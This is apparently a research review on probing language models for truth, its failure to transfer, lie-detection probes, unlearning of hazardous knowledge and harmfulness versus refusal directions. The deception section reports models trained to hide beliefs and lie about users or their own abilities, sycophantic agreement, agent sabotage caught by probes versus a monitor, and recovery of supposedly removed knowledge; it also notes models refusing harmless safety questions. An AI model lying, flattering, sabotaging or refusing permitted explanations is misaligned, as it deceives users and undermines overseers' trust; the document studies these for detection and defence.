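Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, varied how much work it takes to judge whether a statement is true. The easiest statements gave the country of one city. A harder example was that exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany, and other statements gave the result of a calculation. Probes could read truth from the early to middle layers for simple facts, but only from later layers for arithmetic and for counting over longer lists. Probes trained on simple facts transferred much less well to statements that require intermediate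 results. In some early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, these probes almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones.

Foreseeing harm often requires an intermediate result too. For example, a model may need to work out what two products contain before it can predict what they do together. If probes have trouble with counting cities, they may also have trouble with this. But a model could have memorized the warning about bleach as a single fact and not need the extra step.

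The most direct comparison between facts and common sense comes from an older paper, *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), which tests probes that predict whether a model's own answer is correct across ten datasets. Most of the apparent transfer between datasets disappeared after the researchers subtracted what could already be predicted from the model's output probabilities. Some transfer remained among three sets of factual questions and among three tests that the paper groups as commonsense reasoning. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored 0.85 on trivia questions and 0.92 on WinoBias, one of the commonsense tests.

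So the hidden states contained a lot of information about commonsense errors, but a probe trained on trivia was a poor way to read it. But the tasks also differ in format. In WinoBias, the model has to identify which person a pronoun refers to, while in the trivia questions it has to give a name. We therefore can't tell from this result whether a probe would fail to transfer from "Bleach contains" to "Mixing bleach with another cleaner causes" if both were plain statements.

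Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results on transfer in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one of these transferred well to the others. The ethical examples were 4,000 short descriptions of behaviour, such as "I told the jury the correct information", where "true" means people would generally consider the behaviour ethical. This is the best evidence here that a probe trained on facts can provide information about norms.

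However, it covers clear cases, and judging whether an act is ethical differs from predicting its consequences. People can agree that a helpful act is kind without noticing that it is dangerous. None of the five categories specifically tests the effects of everyday actions or the preconditions for doing something safely.

Probes for different tasks point in unrelated directions, and other researchers have concluded from this that models represent truth differently for each task. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probe directions were close to perpendicular, and that training on a mixture of other tasks didn't solve the problem. In *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026), the directions for science questions, biology questions and questions about common misconceptions had cosine similarities of at most 0.31 in five small models, and most were much closer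 to zero.

Ying and colleagues give a reason to be cautious about such comparisons. Hidden states have thousands of dimensions but vary mainly along a few of them, so two probes can look unrelated because they differ in dimensions that hardly affect their output. They therefore weight the comparison by $\Sigma$, the covariance of the test data:

$$\cos_{\Sigma}(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^{T}\Sigma w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{T}\Sigma w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^{T}\Sigma w_B}}$$

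where $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the two probe directions. This measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Low cosines are therefore weaker evidence of separate representations than they look. Actual failures to transfer are harder to dismiss, but they show only that a particular probe missed any general direction. When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their domains together, it did well on all of them.

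### Transfer to deception

Truth probes do much worse when a user or an instruction leads a model to say something false. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on ordinary truth scored only about 0.55 on answers that a model had changed to agree with a user who claimed expertise, and on statements it made when instructed to pretend to be dishonest.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for the cause. They had three models play 15 characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 answers from the characters and from the ordinary assistant. In the first test, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed just by recognizing the character's prompt. In the second, true and false answers both followed the character's prompt. A separate test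 used questions for which the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer obeyed it.

The table gives AUROC scores for Llama 3.3 70B. One of the probes, from *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), reads the model's hidden state while the model answers a follow-up question about whether it has just lied.

| Probe | Training material | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Truth breaks an instruction |
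|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original truth probe | Statements about cities and translations | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| Truth probe adapted to chat | The same statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Follow-up question probe | Honest and dishonest answers about cities | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| New probe from von Klinski and colleagues | Simple facts, some with instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

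The last column suggests that the earlier probes had partly learned to detect obedience, which usually accompanies truth in their training data. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) lists other things probes have mistakenly learned to detect, including negation, text probability and style.

The new probe also learned from elementary encyclopedic facts about cities, translations and the symbols of chemical elements. The main change was that some examples came with an instruction to give the wrong answer, so the true answer was no longer always the obedient one. Its perfect score in the last column is unsurprising, because its training included the same kind of conflict. Its scores on the characters, at or above 0.900 in all three models, are more impressive. If this result holds up, the problem with the earlier probes was how researchers presented the facts to the model, not which facts they chose.

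The original probe's low score is harder to explain, because the chat format may account for only part of it. The probe was not trained on any chat-formatted text, and adapting it to chat helped a lot. But *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) describes a similar probe, using the same model, that scored 0.92 on simple facts in chat format. The characters or the freer wording of their answers may account for the rest of the low score.

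Cooney and colleagues studied a harder case, models trained to lie. They trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide a belief, and checked the models' written reasoning to confirm that they held it. One believed that the user was a woman and used feminine French forms, but when asked, denied having any information about the user's gender. The three detectors that used hidden states or output probabilities had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 on lies requested by a prompt, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained lies (chance is 0.5). A judge that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the belief.

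These models lied about the user or about their own behaviour or mathematical ability. No relation in Wikidata, ConceptNet or ATOMIC covers what a language model believes about its user or intends to do. The drop may have occurred because the subject matter was unfamiliar or because the models had been trained to lie. Training a model to lie about the locations of cities would help to separate these explanations.

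Cooney and colleagues also found a calibration error in an influential earlier probe. Correcting the error lowered the probe's detection rate from the reported 96% or more, with 1% false alarms, to 73.2%. Probes still show promise, though. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes trained on a much larger collection of falsehoods caught more steps of sabotage by AI agents than a second model monitoring the agents did.

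### Does the choice of facts matter?

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the facts, the instructions to be honest or dishonest, the layer and the tokens. The instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the set of facts explained only 2.5%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 71.0% and 4.5%.

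This is good evidence that researchers who want to detect deception should worry more about the instructions than about the topic of the training facts. It is weaker evidence that encyclopedic facts can substitute for other knowledge, because all the training sets consisted of factual statements and the study didn't compare them with statements about effects, reactions or norms.

The design should also keep the probe from depending much on the content of the statements. Each statement appears twice, once after an honest instruction and once after a dishonest one, and the probe has to tell which instruction preceded it. The researchers removed the last five tokens so that the probe couldn't detect whether the statement was true. They wanted the probe to depend little on content, but a method for finding what a model knows about a hazard would have to depend on it.

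Encyclopedic facts have one large advantage for this kind of work. von Klinski and colleagues could keep only questions with a clear yes-or-no answer that the ordinary assistant got right, so they could be fairly sure that a character's wrong answer contradicted something the model knew. With questions about what PersonX wants, they would have had trouble saying which answers were false. Developing a method on questions with clear answers makes sense, as long as somebody later tests it on questions whose answers are less clear.

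### Removing hazardous knowledge

A developer may want a model to lose dangerous knowledge, rather than just refuse to share it. The standard test is WMDP, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Its 3,668 multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity serve as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge.

The paper also proposes a removal method that disrupts the model's hidden states on hazardous text and is designed to leave them unchanged on ordinary text. In Zephyr-7B, this lowered accuracy on the biology questions from about 64% to 31%, where guessing would give 25%. Accuracy on a broad test of general knowledge fell by only about one point. The method works on whole passages, so it doesn't rely on triples or a theory of where models store facts.

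Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) did rely on such a theory in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They used research into factual recall to find the parts of a model that look up facts about a subject, and changed only those parts. They tested this on CounterFact and on a dataset about which sport an athlete plays. Removal aimed at the lookup stage held up better than methods that chose parts by their effect on the output, both when they reworded the questions and when they tried to teach the model the facts again.

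This is a success for research on encyclopedic relations, but it is unclear how far it carries over to hazardous knowledge. Which sport an athlete plays is a single association with one answer. Dangerous expertise includes such facts, but also how to carry out a procedure, what has to be in place first and what to do when something goes wrong, so there may be no single lookup to disrupt. The results for sports facts and CounterFact can't show whether the success extends to this broader knowledge, and a failure there wouldn't contradict them.

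In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) recovered much of the supposedly removed knowledge from models treated with the WMDP paper's method. The method seems to have made the knowledge harder to reach without erasing most of it. It didn't use sports facts or CounterFact, so its failure can't be attributed to them. If anything, the failure is a reason to try the more targeted approach on hazardous material, in a controlled setting and with separate measures for isolated facts, causes and procedures.

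WMDP's multiple-choice questions show the right answer next to three wrong ones, so a low score suggests that the model can't recognize the answer in that format. The benchmark doesn't measure whether the model can combine several harmless facts into something harmful, and no list of dangerous triples would capture that ability either.

### Physical safety and social norms

*SafeText* (Levy, Allaway and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to everyday harm. It pairs each of 367 real-life situations with safe and physically unsafe advice. The unsafe advice isn't openly violent, so a model needs common sense to recognize that following it would hurt someone. The language models of the time sometimes produced unsafe advice and had difficulty rejecting it. Those models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

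In *Social Chemistry 101*, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) collected 292,000 rules of thumb about social behaviour, such as "It is expected that you report crimes". Annotators labelled the rules along 12 dimensions, including whether the behaviour is good or bad, whether it is legal, and how much cultural pressure people feel to follow the rule. This fills much of the last row of the table of relations. The dimensions serve some of the same purposes as qualifiers in Wikidata. For example, they can show that a rule is widely expected but isn't a legal duty. The rules still reflect their contributors' own views, which can include prejudice, as ConceptNet's stereotypes show.

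Researchers have mostly used these collections to judge what models write or to train models that write better judgments. Outputs are the right place to start because unsafe advice does harm when a model gives it, but outputs alone can't distinguish a model that lacks the knowledge that the advice is dangerous from one that has this knowledge and gives the advice anyway. More training on physical hazards might fix the first problem, while the second would require changing how the model uses its knowledge.

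SafeText's format would suit probing because each situation comes with both safe and unsafe advice, much as Marks and Tegmark's statements come in true and false versions. A researcher could train a probe on simple facts, then test whether it scores "This advice is safe to follow" higher for the safe advice than for the unsafe advice. The researcher would first need to check whether the unsafe advice is also shorter, stranger or less probable, because the probe could then succeed by detecting one of those differences instead of safety.

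### Harmfulness, refusal and persona directions

Research on safety inside models relies less on relation schemes than research on knowledge does. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) examined how chat models process harmful requests. Hidden states at the end of the user's instruction grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, while those at the template tokens just before the model's reply grouped by whether the model would refuse. The two groupings didn't always match, so a model can apparently represent a request as harmful without refusing it, or refuse a request it doesn't represent as harmful.

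The researchers then shifted hidden states along each direction. Either shift could make a model refuse, but the two had opposite effects on a task designed to separate them. This is stronger evidence than the groupings alone, because it shows the model's behaviour depends on both directions. The distinction matters in practice because a safety test that measured only refusals would miss a change in how the model judges harm.

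Other researchers look for directions that correspond to a model's character. *The Geometry of Lies* (Mahadik and Skapars, 2026) describes a deception monitor built from the difference between eight deceptive personas and seven honest ones. Neither approach starts with a triple, and a persona would be hard to describe as a subject, a relation and an object. The features and readouts from the previous section, such as the word "dangerous" appearing after a large dose of Tylenol, don't start with a triple either. So it would be wrong to say that interpretability has ignored safety because it began with Wikidata.

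Recognizing a harmful request is different from predicting whether an action will cause harm. Someone who asks which cleaners to combine for a stubborn stain has made an innocent request that could end badly, and a model that reliably detects malicious requests might miss the danger. Models also sometimes refuse to explain why certain cleaners are dangerous together because the question sounds threatening. To help in both cases, a model needs to know what the mixture causes, and neither a harmfulness direction nor a refusal direction has to contain that knowledge.

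To test how closely the two are connected, a researcher could write pairs of innocent requests, identical except that carrying out one of them would be dangerous, and compare the hidden states at the end of each instruction. If the dangerous request scored higher on the harmfulness direction, the direction would seem to reflect consequences as well as the kind of request. If it didn't, the researcher could ask the model what would happen if someone carried out the request. A correct answer would suggest that the model has learned about the danger but doesn't use that knowledge when processing the request.

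### Coverage in recent surveys

Surveys make it hard to find out which kinds of knowledge researchers have tested. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts explanation methods by model architecture. Its overview table gives six properties of each method, including the model researchers applied it to and whether it explains one prediction or general behaviour, but not the kind of knowledge tested. The table therefore lists ROME as a method for GPT-2 XL without showing that it was tested on facts about named entities.

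Barez and colleagues organize their survey around methods and six research orientations, which they compare by goals, assumptions and trade-offs. Their chapter on safety applications covers erasing concepts, editing knowledge, steering and monitoring. This organization is sensible, but readers can miss a gap in one kind of knowledge, because an editing method counts as available for safety work whether its developers tested it on capital cities or on the effects of household chemicals.

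A survey that isn't organized by kind of knowledge can't show that nobody has studied a particular kind. Papers that introduce new methods could report, in a few lines, which relations they used, how many correct answers each relation allows, and whether the subjects are entities, objects or actions. Readers could then see much more easily where a result applies.

The most useful missing experiment on truth probes is a small one. A researcher could take a probe trained on statements about cities, with the controls that von Klinski and colleagues added, and test it on two sets of statements about household products. One set would cover what a product contains, and the other what happens when someone uses it in a certain way. The researcher could use chemistry references to check which statements are true, and match the sets for length, negation and the probability the model assigns to the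 text. The second set should include some false claims that many people believe, because the probe's mistakes would matter most on those.
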